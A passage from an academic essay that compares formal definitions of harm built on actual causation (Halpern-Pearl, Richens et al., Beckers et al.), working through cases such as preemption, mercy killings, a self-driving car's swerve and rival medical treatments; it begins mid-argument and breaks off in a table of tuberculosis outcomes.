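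Beckers and colleagues have the intuition that the drone harmed the refugees, and their definition supports it. Let B = 1 if the drone bombs the refugees, R = 1 if the rebels kill them, and D = 1 if they die, with R = not B and D = B or R. In fact, B = 1 and R = 0. If we set B to 0 and hold R at 0, the refugees live. The case is a problem for the CCA only if the drone would otherwise have bombed no one, because the rebels would then have killed the refugees. If the drone would have bombed the rebels instead, the refugees would have survived, and the CCA would also imply that the drone harmed them.

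### Worlds that the model rules out

In step 3 of the Batman calculation, Batman's heart is healthy and a flaming cannonball hits him but does not kill him, which the equation for K rules out. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, makes this objection about Billy, whose aim is perfect in the standard model but who must miss for the test to work. He accepts the verdict but thinks the test reaches it for the wrong reason. In his view, the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle is simply evidence that Billy did not break it.

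Beckers (2025) argues in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* that we should consider such situations because we are rarely certain of every detail of a causal model, and so should also take an interest in simpler models that fit what happened. His new definition removes certain arrows and leaves open what would happen without them. In the bottle case, he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering. The bottle still shatters if Suzy hits it, but if she doesn't, it may or may not shatter. It might therefore have survived if she had not thrown, so her throw counts as a cause. The same treatment would presumably work for Batman.

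Impossible situations cause more trouble in another example from Beckers and colleagues. An agent must choose which of two children will live, and either choice is equally bad for the agent. The CCA implies that choosing the first child does the agent no harm, since the alternative would have been no better. Their definition implies that it does, because if we hold fixed the fact that the first child lives and switch the choice to the second, both children live. The same holds if the agent chooses the second child. Beckers and colleagues seem content with this result, but the agent never had the option of saving both. It would be more natural to say that whoever forced the choice did the harm.

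### Two Shooters under the modified test

The paper that defines harm this way does not discuss two gunmen who fire at once, but its definition can be applied to the case. Each shot fails the but-for test, and holding the other shot at its actual value changes nothing, so neither is a cause of Z's death. Z lives if both shots are removed, so the two together meet the second condition. They also meet the third, because neither shot meets the second condition alone. With survival as the default, the pair of shots therefore harmed Z, but neither shot did so individually.

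Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest that burns when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to start the fire. He calls the lightning and the match *parts* of a cause.

The Minimal Plurality Account implies the same result. When holding variables fixed makes no difference, the last two conditions of the modified test are nearly the same as the account's two conditions. Adding the blackbird's song to the shots violates the test's third condition and the account's second. In Three Shooters, where any two of the three shots are together fatal, each pair of shots is a cause, but the set of all three is not.

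The definition also yields the account's least popular verdict. In Deadly Mixture, X and Y inject Z with substances that are toxic only in combination, so D = X ∧ Y. If we set either variable to 0, Z lives, so each injection is a cause by itself. The third condition therefore rules out the pair as a cause, because a smaller set within it already passes the test. The definition implies that X and Y each harmed Z, but not that the two injections harmed him together.

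| Case | Minimal Plurality Account | Modified test with survival as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Two Shooters | The pair harms; neither shot does alone | The same |
| Three Shooters | Each pair harms; the trio does not | The same |
| Deadly Mixture | Each injection harms; the pair does not | The same |
| Batman | The heart attack and the cannonball harm together | The heart attack alone harms |
| Late Shooter | The two shots harm together | X's shot alone harms |

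Deadly Mixture also shows that the third condition excludes more than its rationale supports. The condition is meant to remove irrelevant additions like the sneeze, but the second injection is relevant, since the first would have been harmless without it. The condition excludes any group with a member whose removal alone would have saved the victim. Halpern sees this as an advantage because it lets the test distinguish a fire that needs both causes from a fire that needs only one.

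### The earlier definition counts each shot

The 2001 and 2005 versions let us give other variables values they did not actually have, so we can suppose that Y did not fire. Then Z dies if X fires and lives if X doesn't, so X's shot is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is Y's. A further condition keeps this freedom from making Billy's throw a cause. It requires, roughly, that the outcome still follow from the supposed cause when we return variables along the causal route to their actual values. If Suzy doesn't throw and we return Billy's hit to its actual value of 0, his throw no longer breaks the bottle.

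Beckers and colleagues say that most of their paper applies unchanged to other definitions of actual causation, but the choice of definition matters in Two Shooters. The 2005 version implies that each gunman harms Z, which Carlson and colleagues think is the correct verdict. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still uses the modified version but lists several later rivals. Some of these define a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The simplest test of this kind also counts each shot as a cause, since each is sufficient by itself.

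One of Halpern's reasons for giving up the earlier verdict was an example in which an assassin changes his mind and does not poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. The modified version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

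The victim survives if there is an antidote *or* no poison, and both are true. This equation has the same form as the one for Two Shooters, so a rule that uses only the equations cannot count each gunman as a cause of death without also counting the unneeded antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from examples of this type that a definition of causation needs more than structural equations. They also rank situations by how normal they are, and consider only those at least as normal as what actually happened. This allows a world where Y doesn't shoot anyone, but arguably excludes one with poison in the coffee. The restriction would need careful handling in Batman's case, since it isn't normal to survive a direct hit from a flaming cannonball.

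A simpler way to conclude that each gunman harms Z would be to say that an event harms a person if it is part of a cause that harms her. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes on his definition. X and Y would then each harm Z, while the cannonball and the shot into the corpse would still do no harm, because they are not parts of any cause. This is better than plural harm, on which belonging to a harmful group means very little. The unneeded antidote remains a difficulty, however, and similar cases can involve harm. If a man blocks a road that no rescuer was going to use, his act and the absence of a rescuer together form a cause of the victim's death, so on this proposal he harmed the victim.

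### Which variables the model includes

Without the variables S and K, Batman's case has the same equation as Two Shooters, so the heart attack harms him only together with the cannonball. Adding variables can also change the verdict about the gunmen.

Halpern, following a suggestion from an anonymous reviewer, adds three variables to the forest fire to record how it started. For the gunmen, let P = 1 if only X's bullet strikes Z, Q = 1 if only Y's does, and R = 1 if both do:

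P = X and not Y

Q = Y and not X

R = X and Y

D = P or Q or R

The actual values are P = 0, Q = 0 and R = 1. If we set X to 0 and hold Q at 0, then P, Q and R are all 0 and Z lives. X's shot is now a cause by itself, and so is Y's. If a modeler instead adds only Q and writes D = X or Q, then X's shot is a cause and Y's is not even part of a cause.

| Variables added to X, Y and D | What harms Z |
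|---|---|
| None | The two shots together |
| P, Q and R | Each shot by itself |
| Q only | X's shot |
| P only | Y's shot |

All four models give the same results for who would have lived or died if either gunman, or both, had not fired. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a feature, because the variables we include show what we care about. Someone who adds only Q cares only about whether X's shot was responsible. That fairly describes an inquiry into causes, but it is less satisfying as an account of whether a man did harm, because a prosecutor and a defense lawyer could both use true equations and reach opposite verdicts.

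Beckers and colleagues use a single variable for the whole outcome, so we cannot hold parts of the outcome fixed. If how Z died is part of the outcome, this rule prevents us from holding Q fixed, and the original verdict returns. But K also describes a way in which Batman did not die, so the same reasoning would remove the solution to his case.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether a verdict settles as we add variables. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model where it settles, but if it keeps changing, an opponent can fairly attack any model in the series. The models with only P or only Q fail this check, because adding the missing variables makes both shots causes. The model with no extra variables also fails. This somewhat supports the view that each gunman harmed Z, although further variables might change the verdict again. Halpern and Hitchcock wrote that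 nobody had yet worked out in general when such verdicts remain stable.

They accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, since the world determines the equations but not the choice of variables. Beckers and colleagues likewise do not expect a unique correct model for a case of harm. They argue that a case cannot be debated properly until its causal structure is stated. That is true of Batman, where the extra variables record something everyone already believes. But in Two Shooters, people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about whether to include Q.

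### Unequal contributions

So far, the causes have been equally powerful. Halpern considers two companies that pollute a river and kill its fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. The verdict depends on how much it takes to kill the fish:

| Amount that kills the fish | Modified definition | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company is a cause | Each company is a cause |
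| 80 kg | Only A is a cause | A is a cause; B is one if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg |
| 50 kg | The two together are a cause | Each company is a cause |

Halpern doesn't know the right answer for the middle row. The law would typically treat B as a contributor. He suggests handling the case with a separate measure of blame that considers what B knew about the amounts. B's status on the earlier versions depends, strangely, on what A could have done but didn't.

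Dyrkolbotn shows that the modified definition has the same kind of problem. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, changing her act alone would have saved him. She is therefore a cause by herself, so the third condition rules out the pair, and Jane is not even part of a cause. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have died unless both women had acted differently, so Jane becomes part of a cause. It is hard to see why Jane's responsibility for the poison in Bob's body should depend on Julie's options.

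The size of Jane's share hardly affects whether she is part of a cause. If she had given 99 percent of a lethal dose and Julie could have given nothing, Jane would still not be part of a cause. But if we replace Julie with two women, Mary and Mia, who each give 99 percent, Jane's half dose becomes part of a cause, even though it is a smaller fraction of the total than before. Any two of the three doses are now enough to kill Bob, as in Three Shooters.

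The contrastive form of the test solves a similar problem in Torturers, where X's button alone would have caused 100 units of pain and Y's alone 75. X's act by itself caused 100 units rather than 75, but only the two acts together caused 100 rather than none, so the pair does 100 units of harm, as on Feit's quantified account. The contrastive form doesn't help with Jane, because Bob either lives or dies, and Julie's act alone makes that difference.

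Dyrkolbotn blames the third condition. He thinks that if an event would have made the difference once we changed some of the known causes, we should count it as a cause unless a further variable shows that it was preempted. For the cannonball, K = 0 shows this, but nothing in the model of Jane and Julie shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working.

His last example is also a problem for the 2005 version. Jane gives Bob a lethal dose of poison, and June and Julie each give him an antidote. One antidote would have saved him, but two together act like a dose of poison, and Bob dies. He would have lived if either June or Julie had done nothing, so each of them is a cause of his death. Jane is not, because the two antidotes would have killed him without her. On the definition of harm built on the modified test, June and Julie therefore harmed Bob, but Jane did not.

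## When the act prevented something worse

In most of the cases so far, the backup cause would have done the same damage as the actual cause. Sometimes it would have done more, as in Dark Knight, where a coach chokes a man he would otherwise have dismembered. Such an act prevents worse, in that it averts a worse outcome by producing a bad one. On the CCA, the choking benefited its victim because the harm it averted was greater than the harm it caused. Hardly anyone accepts this about the coach, but most people reason this way about a surgeon who amputates a foot to save a patient's life.

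### The two thieves and the mercy shot

Richens and colleagues describe a theft and a shooting that have the same equations but seem to call for opposite verdicts.

In the theft case, Bob is carrying $2 through a market, followed by two thieves, Alice and Eve. Alice notices Eve and acts first, stealing $1. Eve is the better thief and would have taken the whole $2, but Alice's theft prevents her from robbing Bob, perhaps because he is already calling the police.

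In the shooting case, a torturer has captured a man and is about to torture him to death. A marksman is too far away to rescue the captive and has a clear shot at him but not at the torturer. The marksman shoots the captive, who dies painlessly.

Let E = 1 if the greater threat (Eve or the torturer) is present, and A = 1 if Alice steals or the marksman fires. Let L = 1 if the victim suffers the lesser damage and G = 1 if he suffers the greater. Y is how well he fares:

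A = E

L = A

G = E and not L

Y = 2 if L = 0 and G = 0; Y = 1 if L = 1; Y = 0 if L = 0 and G = 1

2 stands for keeping both dollars or surviving, 1 for keeping one dollar or dying painlessly, and 0 for losing everything or dying under torture. In the actual case, E, A, L and Y are all 1, and G is 0. The default action is A = 0, which means not stealing or not firing.

| Measure | G under the default | Y under the default | Harm |
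|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm (every path counts) | 1 | 0 | max{0, 0 − 1} = 0 |
| Direct harm (arrow from L to G blocked) | 0 | 2 | max{0, 2 − 1} = 1 |

These figures hold for both cases. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft, as they did when Alice stole Bob's golf clubs, and total harm for the mercy shot. The marksman fired because of how his shot would affect the torturer's plans, so a measure that ignored this effect would leave out his reason for firing. They add that the shot's direct harm is still 1, which is the right figure for someone who wants to know whether shooting people is harmful in itself.

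As with the golf clubs, the indirect benefit is 0, because nobody can torture him once he is dead. Only the total reflects the torture that the shot spared him.

Richens and colleagues argue that using either measure for both cases would give a wrong verdict about one of them. That is true if the intuitions about the cases are right, but it does not explain them. The only reason Richens and colleagues give for treating the cases differently is the marksman's purpose, and their model has no variable for that.

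### Harm and strict harm

Beckers and colleagues give both answers within one definition. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a stationary car on a highway. The manufacturer's standard allows the driver ten seconds to take control, but the cars will collide in eight. The software steers the car into the safety fence, which injures the driver. If it had done nothing, the collision with the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

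Let C = 1 if the stationary car is there, F = 1 if the software steers into the fence, and K = 1 if the cars collide:

F = C

K = C and not F

The driver's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. In fact C = 1, F = 1 and K = 0, so his utility is 0.5. The default is that he is unhurt.

To test for harm, we set F to 0 and hold K at its actual value of 0. The driver then hits nothing and has utility 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused an injury rather than no injury. The injury's utility is below the default, so the car harmed him.

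Strict harm also requires that the actual outcome be no better than the one that follows when we again set F to 0 but hold nothing fixed. In that case K = 1 and the driver's utility is 0, which is worse than the actual 0.5, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues made this a separate condition because they expect intuitions to differ.

They also point out that whenever an act harms someone without strictly harming him, the alternative would have strictly harmed him. A car that did nothing would have strictly harmed this driver, since steering would have left him better off. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its car harmed the driver and argue that the harm was justified.

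The car, the theft and the mercy shot all have the same model, apart from the scale of the utilities. If the default is that Bob keeps his $2 and that the captive survives, then Alice and the marksman each did harm, but neither did strict harm. We could separate the two cases by lowering the captive's default to the death that awaited him. But being tortured to death would then not fall below the default, so the torturer would have done no harm by carrying out his plan.

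### The driver's objection

The driver denies that the car had only two options. He says that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. We can represent this by letting F = 2 if the car alerts him, with a utility of 1. Steering into the fence left him worse off than that option would have, even with nothing held fixed, so it strictly harmed him.

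On the original CCA, the new option matters only if the car would have used it, whereas strict harm requires only that *some* available alternative would have been better for the driver.

Part of the dispute is factual, since it depends on the driver's skill. But the car may lack the option because the manufacturer left it out, and it is unclear why that should count in the manufacturer's favor. If it did, a company could keep its cars from strictly harming anyone by giving them very few options. The driver can reply that designing the car was also an act, and that the company had better alternatives when it did so.

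### The choice between two children

The "no better" condition for strict harm includes ties. The effect is clearest in the case of the agent who must choose which of two children will live, and who is equally badly off either way. On this definition, choosing the first child both harms and strictly harms the agent, because the other choice would have left her no worse off.

Now suppose that losing the first child would have been very slightly worse for her. Saving him still harms her, but no longer strictly. So a parent who loves both children equally strictly harms herself whichever she saves, while a parent with a slight preference can avoid strict harm by following it. It is hard to believe that such a small difference matters this much.

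Beckers and colleagues cannot simply exclude ties. If Batman had not had his heart attack, the cannonball would have left him just as badly off, so excluding ties would imply that the heart attack did not strictly harm him. They do distinguish ties where the alternative leads to the same outcome, as for Batman, from ties where it leads to a different outcome of equal value, as for the parent. A revised condition could accept only the first kind. But the verdict on Batman's heart attack would then depend on whether being killed by a cannonball counts as a different outcome from dying of heart failure.

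### Many Threats and Tear Gas

Beckers and colleagues describe Many Threats, a case from Carlson and colleagues, as essentially the same as the case of the car with two options. Carlson and colleagues judge that Many Threats involves no harm. They use it against causal accounts on which a state is a harm if the person would have been better off without it, because these accounts imply that the case does involve harm. They think the contrastive version avoids this result, since the act does not cause the bad outcome *rather than* a good one. Beckers and colleagues reply that the act does cause the bad outcome rather than a good one on their own definition of causation, which they show by holding K at 0.

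Their verdict on Tear Gas is the opposite. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could have left Batman alone. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg say that the spraying intuitively harms Batman, though the CCA implies that it doesn't. A referee doubted that this was a case of preemption, since it doesn't involve two potential causes, one of which stops the other. Johansson and Risberg reply that it is a counterexample to the CCA whatever we call it.

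Suppose Batman's utility is 1 if he is left alone, 0.5 with gas in one eye and 0 with gas in both. The Joker sprays one eye, so Batman ends up at 0.5 and would otherwise have been at 0, exactly like the driver. The difference is that the Joker could have left him at 1. Beckers and colleagues represent the Joker's options with a three-valued variable that includes leaving Batman alone. On their definition, the spraying is a strict harm.

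The table compares these verdicts. On the CCA none of the acts is a harm, assuming that the car would otherwise have done nothing.

| Case | Verdict its authors expect | Total harm, compared with doing nothing | Direct harm, compared with doing nothing | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's theft | Harm | 0 | 1 | Harm, not strict |
| Mercy shot | No harm | 0 | 1 | Harm, not strict |
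| Car with two options (like Many Threats) | No harm | 0 | 0.5 | Harm, not strict |
| Car that could alert the driver | Disputed | 0 | 0.5 | Strict harm |
| Tear Gas | Harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | Strict harm |

Measuring total harm against doing nothing, as Immerman's account does, gives the expected verdict in every case except the theft, and so does counting only strict harm. So if the expected verdicts are right, Alice's case is the main problem.

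### Whether the agent could have spared the victim

Many Threats and Tear Gas suggest that averting something worse cancels the harm only if the agent could not have spared the victim altogether. This condition explains the verdicts on the Joker and the coach, and why the driver's claim about the alert matters. It is close to the Maximizing Account, on which an act harms someone if the agent could have left her better off, and it has the same problem with the $100 gift. Using a default utility avoids that problem, but the choice of default then needs to be defended.

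The verdict also depends on which options and events the model includes. In Seana Shiffrin's example, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and accidentally breaks her arm. Shiffrin thinks the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have saved her without breaking her arm. Beckers and colleagues say that if Veronica could not have, the rescue did no harm, whatever the default. Yet the case of the car with two options has the same structure, and they say the car did harm. The verdicts differ because their model of the car case has a variable for the crash the car avoided, while their model of the rescue has none for the drowning. If we add a variable for the drowning and make the default that Betty is safe and unhurt, the rescue harms her too, though not strictly.

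If Alice had left Bob alone, Eve would have taken his $2. But Alice could have warned him, or given the dollar back once Eve had gone, whereas the marksman could not take back his shot. A defender of the CCA can therefore say that *taking* the dollar benefited Bob and *keeping* it harmed him, since he would have had $2 if Alice had returned it and Eve had stayed away. This explains the intuition about Alice without blocking any path.

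The explanation doesn't extend to injuries that nobody can undo. Suppose a bully breaks Bob's finger out of spite, and this happens to scare off a man who was about to break Bob's arm. The bully had no other way to scare the man off. Most people would probably still say that the bully harmed Bob, although the bully is in the same position as the car with two options.

### The agent's purpose

The car steers into the fence to avoid the crash, whereas the bully doesn't care about Bob's arm. Alice and the marksman differ in the same way, so their cases may not share a model. The equation A = E fits the marksman, who fires only because the torturer is there. It fits Alice less well, because she was already following Bob and would presumably have robbed him even if Eve had stayed at home.

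Neither formal definition uses this equation, since both set A directly. The equation would also be an unreliable guide to purpose, because a competitive thief who steals only when a rival is nearby would satisfy it, yet be no kinder to Bob than Alice is.

Beckers and colleagues accept that people can judge two acts differently even when their causal structure is the same. In the 2024 version of their paper, an officer has two soldiers, one loyal and the other an enemy spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders. If the officer orders them to shoot, the loyal soldier kills the victim. If he doesn't, the spy kills the victim. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death by giving the order, but much less right to say that he caused it by keeping quiet. A common remedy is to add norms to the theory of causation, but Beckers and colleagues don't pursue the issue because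 it isn't specific to harm.

Adding purposes to a theory of harm creates a problem that adding norms to a theory of causation may not. If the marksman had known nothing about the torture and shot the captive out of hatred, the captive would have died the same painless death and escaped the same torture. If purpose determines harm, only the hateful shot, not the merciful one, harmed him, even though he fared the same in both cases. This conflicts with the lesson of Bradley's boulder example, that intentions bear on blame but not on harm.

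### Harm with a justification

It seems better to let purpose affect whether an act is justified. On this view, the marksman and the car both did harm, and people resist saying so because "you harmed him" sounds like an accusation. The bully did the same kind of harm as the car, but he cannot justify it by what he prevented, because that was not why he acted.

Claims to compensation give this view some support. *Compensating beneficiaries* (2024) argues that people hurt as an unintended side effect of a military rescue may have a claim to compensation even if the rescue was justified and left them no worse off, and even if it saved their lives. If the injured driver has a similar claim against the manufacturer for the cost of his treatment, it is natural to say that the car harmed him.

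A defender of the CCA can reply that the man was harmed only in one respect. For example, the fence may have broken his wrist, while the other car would have fractured his skull but not his wrist. This reply does not work for the theft, because without Alice, Bob would have had less money and been no better off in any other respect. Zhou, who compares people with how they were before, can count the theft as a harm in one respect because Bob went from $2 to $1.

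A drawback of this view is that it counts many acts that nobody regrets as harmful. The surgeon harms the patient whose foot she amputates, and Veronica harms Betty. A promise to do no harm then has to mean doing no *unjustified* harm, which gives doctors less guidance.

The weight a machine gives to harm also matters. Richens and colleagues score an action as V = U − λh, where U is its utility, h is the harm it does, and λ is how heavily harm is penalized. If h is direct harm compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence scores 0.5 − 0.5λ and doing nothing scores 0. Once λ is greater than 1, doing nothing scores higher, so the car ends up in the worse crash. If h is total harm, steering scores 0.5 whatever λ is. So anyone who holds that averting something worse never cancels harm should penalize that harm heavily only if they make an exception for justified acts.

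### If averting worse always cancels the harm

Someone who keeps the CCA can handle the cases of the car, the surgeon and the marksman. But she has to say that Alice left Bob better off by taking his dollar, and that the bully benefited him by breaking his finger. She can still say that Alice and the bully acted wrongly. Alice also owes Bob the dollar because it is his, whether or not she harmed him. The bully has nothing to give back, so if he owes Bob anything, the CCA doesn't explain why.

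Her verdicts also depend on what would have happened otherwise, which the examples stipulate. Suppose Eve had only a 90 percent chance of succeeding, and would have got nothing if she failed. Bob would then have had a 10 percent chance of keeping his $2 if Alice had left him alone. Under the formula for total harm, Alice's theft did 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 units of expected harm and 0.9 units of expected benefit. People may be reluctant to call the theft harmless partly because they doubt that Eve would have succeeded.

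The CCA does not use probabilities, so its verdict depends on a fact about how Bob would have fared without the theft. Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm there is no such fact, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not have been. If that also applies to Bob, the CCA counts the theft as neither a benefit nor a harm to him.

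## Where the two formal definitions disagree

Richens et al. and Beckers et al. published their definitions of harm in the same year, and each group has since argued that the other's definition gives wrong verdicts. The two definitions are closer than this dispute suggests. For deterministic cases with one action and one outcome, Richens et al. describe how to convert their definition into that of Beckers et al. The conversion computes the harm relative to every alternative the agent had, takes the largest value, and counts it only if the victim ended up below the default utility.

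In more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues ask the modeler to choose one alternative and a set of causal paths. Beckers and colleagues instead look for any combination of an alternative and facts held fixed that leaves the victim better off.

### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that such a search finds harm where there is none. In their main example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, must decide whether to swim out. Enemy sharpshooter 1 will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and enemy sharpshooter 2 will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and sharpshooter 2 kills the soldier.

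Let R = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1 if the respective sharpshooters fire, and D = 1 if the soldier dies:

S₁ = R

S₂ = not R

D = not (R and not S₁ and not S₂)

The soldier lives only if the officer swims out and nobody fires. The actual values are R = 0, S₁ = 0, S₂ = 1 and D = 1. If we set R to 1 and hold no other variable fixed, sharpshooter 1 fires and the soldier still dies.

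The modified Halpern–Pearl test also lets us hold S₁ at its actual value of 0. If we then set R to 1, S₂ becomes 0 and the soldier lives, so the officer's staying on the bank caused the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, since otherwise sharpshooter 2 would have done no harm either. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed, and even strictly harmed, the soldier.

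With a rescue attempt as the default action, the path-based definition gives these results:

| Arrows blocked | S₁ | S₂ | D | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From R to both sharpshooters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From R to sharpshooter 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Richens and colleagues accept that the last row is a possible measure of harm, but don't think it is the one we care about here. They compare the rival definition to computing the harm for every set of paths and keeping the largest result.

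The example is awkward for Beckers and colleagues because holding S₁ at 0 is the same step that gives the right verdict when Alice steals Bob's golf clubs before Eve can. In both cases, somebody else holds back because of what the agent did. In the 2024 version of their paper, they respond with the simpler case of the officer and the spy, and treat the problem as one for theories of causation in general. They are probably right, but a definition of harm built on a theory of causation inherits that theory's mistakes. Adding norms may not help either, since the officer is the one with a duty to attempt the rescue.

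### The golf club and the repaid theft

Two other cases concern the default utility. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club, which she has every right to keep. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a club, and Eve does rob him.

Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him. If nobody robs him, it is 0.5 without the club and 1 with it. For Eve to have harmed him, the default utility must be above 0, and 0.5 is the natural choice. If Alice had given Bob the club, his utility would have been 1. The formula in *Quantifying Harm* therefore gives min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5 units of harm for Alice's keeping the club, the same as for the robbery. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making keeping the club Alice's default action.

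When Batman merely keeps golf clubs that Robin would have liked, Beckers and colleagues avoid finding harm by setting the default at Robin having no clubs. That doesn't work in Bob's case, because the robbery has put him below any default on which Eve harmed him. Their default can vary with context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context. They would need a separate default for each woman's act, which is close to having default actions.

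In the other case, Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and takes $100, and his colleague Eve, feeling sorry for him, gives him $100. If the default is the $1 he started with, Bob is not below it, so Alice did not harm him. Holding Eve's gift fixed and removing the theft would leave Bob with $101, but the harm comes to $100 only if the default is at least $101. Bob had no reason to expect that much, and a larger theft would require a larger default. Richens and colleagues instead count $100 of direct harm by Alice.

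This objection is weaker than the one about the golf club. Many people would say that Alice wronged Bob but that he ended up no worse off. Beckers and colleagues also allow variables with times attached, so they could measure Bob's position before Eve's gift, when he was $100 short.

### The doctor who follows the guidelines

The objections in the other direction start with a case in which a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than her original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the act and the default are the same, so the harm is 0.

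Richens and colleagues reply that every act is harmless compared with itself, and that calling something the default does not mean approving of it. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, they would compare it with no treatment.

This answers the charge that their definition cannot detect the harm. It also means the hospital's lawyer and the patient's lawyer can use different defaults and both calculate correctly. The table for the drowning soldier likewise supports Beckers and colleagues' complaint that a modeler who can choose paths freely can choose them to get a particular verdict.

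The choice of default utility can also change which treatment counts as less harmful. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores her to full health but has a small probability p of killing her. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 units of harm and the surgery does an expected p units, so the surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because she has grown used to the medication, the medication does no harm and the surgery does an expected 0.5p units, so the medication is less harmful however small p is.

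### Two treatments, four numbers

The two groups also disagree about the disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Beckers and colleagues agree that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it does less harm. But in the 2026 expansion of *Quantifying Harm*, they calculate an expected harm of 0.16 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2, while Richens and colleagues get 0 and 0.1.

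The figures are easier to compare for 1,000 patients. Half are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to Treatment 2, all independently. Each treatment leaves 200 dead:

| Patients who die | Number | Would have lived untreated | Would have lived on the other treatment | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, by actual causation |
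|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 2, robust | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment 2, not robust, not resistant to Treatment 1 | 60 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treatment 2, not robust, resistant to Treatment 1 | 40 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treatment 1, not allergic to Treatment 2 | 160 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Treatment 1, allergic to Treatment 2 | 40 | No | No | No | No |

Of the 200 patients whom Treatment 2 kills, 100 would have died of the disease if left untreated. The drug killed these 100 before the disease could, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. Richens and colleagues don't count their deaths as harm, so they calculate a harm of 0.1. Beckers and colleagues do count them, because the drug preempted the disease, and calculate a harm of 0.2.

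Richens and colleagues could also reach 0.2 by using direct harm, which would hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill these patients. They handled Alice's theft this way, with Eve as the backup. They don't explain why a backup disease should count when a backup thief does not. Perhaps the disease counts because doctors prescribe a drug in order to change what the disease does.

Beckers and colleagues also differ in comparing each treatment with every alternative, not just with no treatment. If they did this with the simple but-for test, Treatment 2 would harm the 160 patients in the first two rows, and Treatment 1 would also harm 160. The entire difference between 0.16 and 0.2 therefore comes from the 40 patients who would have died whatever anyone prescribed. Treatment 2 kills them, whereas under Treatment 1 the disease does. So this explanation of the doctors' preference depends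 on counting preempted deaths as harm.

The figure of 0.16 for Treatment 1 is hard to accept, since the drug never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. Richens and colleagues say that medicine would normally call such a drug less effective for those patients, not harmful. The figure also depends on what else is available, and would fall to 0 if Treatment 2 went off the market.

Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if no treatment is the default, doctors who treat nobody harm nobody. Someone who only wanted to minimize harm would then withhold Treatment 2, even if it were the only drug available. Richens and colleagues instead use the score U − λh, which is 0.5 for no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so they would withhold the drug only if λ were above 3. But when they apply their method to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, they try λ values of 10 and 100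 and call a relatively large λ appropriate. With λ = 10, Treatment 2 scores −0.2, so the objection applies at the values they use for medicine.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by treating being cured as the default. Of the 500 patients who die untreated, one treatment or the other would have saved 460, so withholding treatment does 0.46 units of harm. But their choice also has the odd consequence that curing a patient of a deadly disease doesn't benefit her, because they count an outcome as a benefit only if it is better than the default.

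Beckers and colleagues see the same dispute in a debate about precision medicine. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn would treat a patient whenever the treatment helps on average. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would also consider how likely the treatment is to harm or benefit her compared with no treatment. Mueller and Pearl use the but-for test and in effect take no treatment as the default, so Beckers and colleagues think their objections apply to this approach too.

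The two definitions also differ in how easily a computer can apply them. To apply the definition of Beckers and colleagues, a computer has to check every option. Richens and colleagues object that even their own simple aripiprazole model allows any dose in a continuous range, so nobody could list the options. They can easily apply their own formula to the model, and they find that a lower dose could remove 90 percent of the expected harm while reducing the treatment's effect by 2 percent.

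### Three treatments in a circle

The tuberculosis treatments that Sawant and Stensrud rank in a circle raise an objection from outside the exchange. Patients with latent tuberculosis can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. From worst to best, the outcomes are:

1. death within a year;
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis;
3. multidrug-resistant tuberculosis;
4. latent tuberculosis;
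5. a cure with side effects;
6. a cure without side effects.

In one version, the population consists of four groups:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
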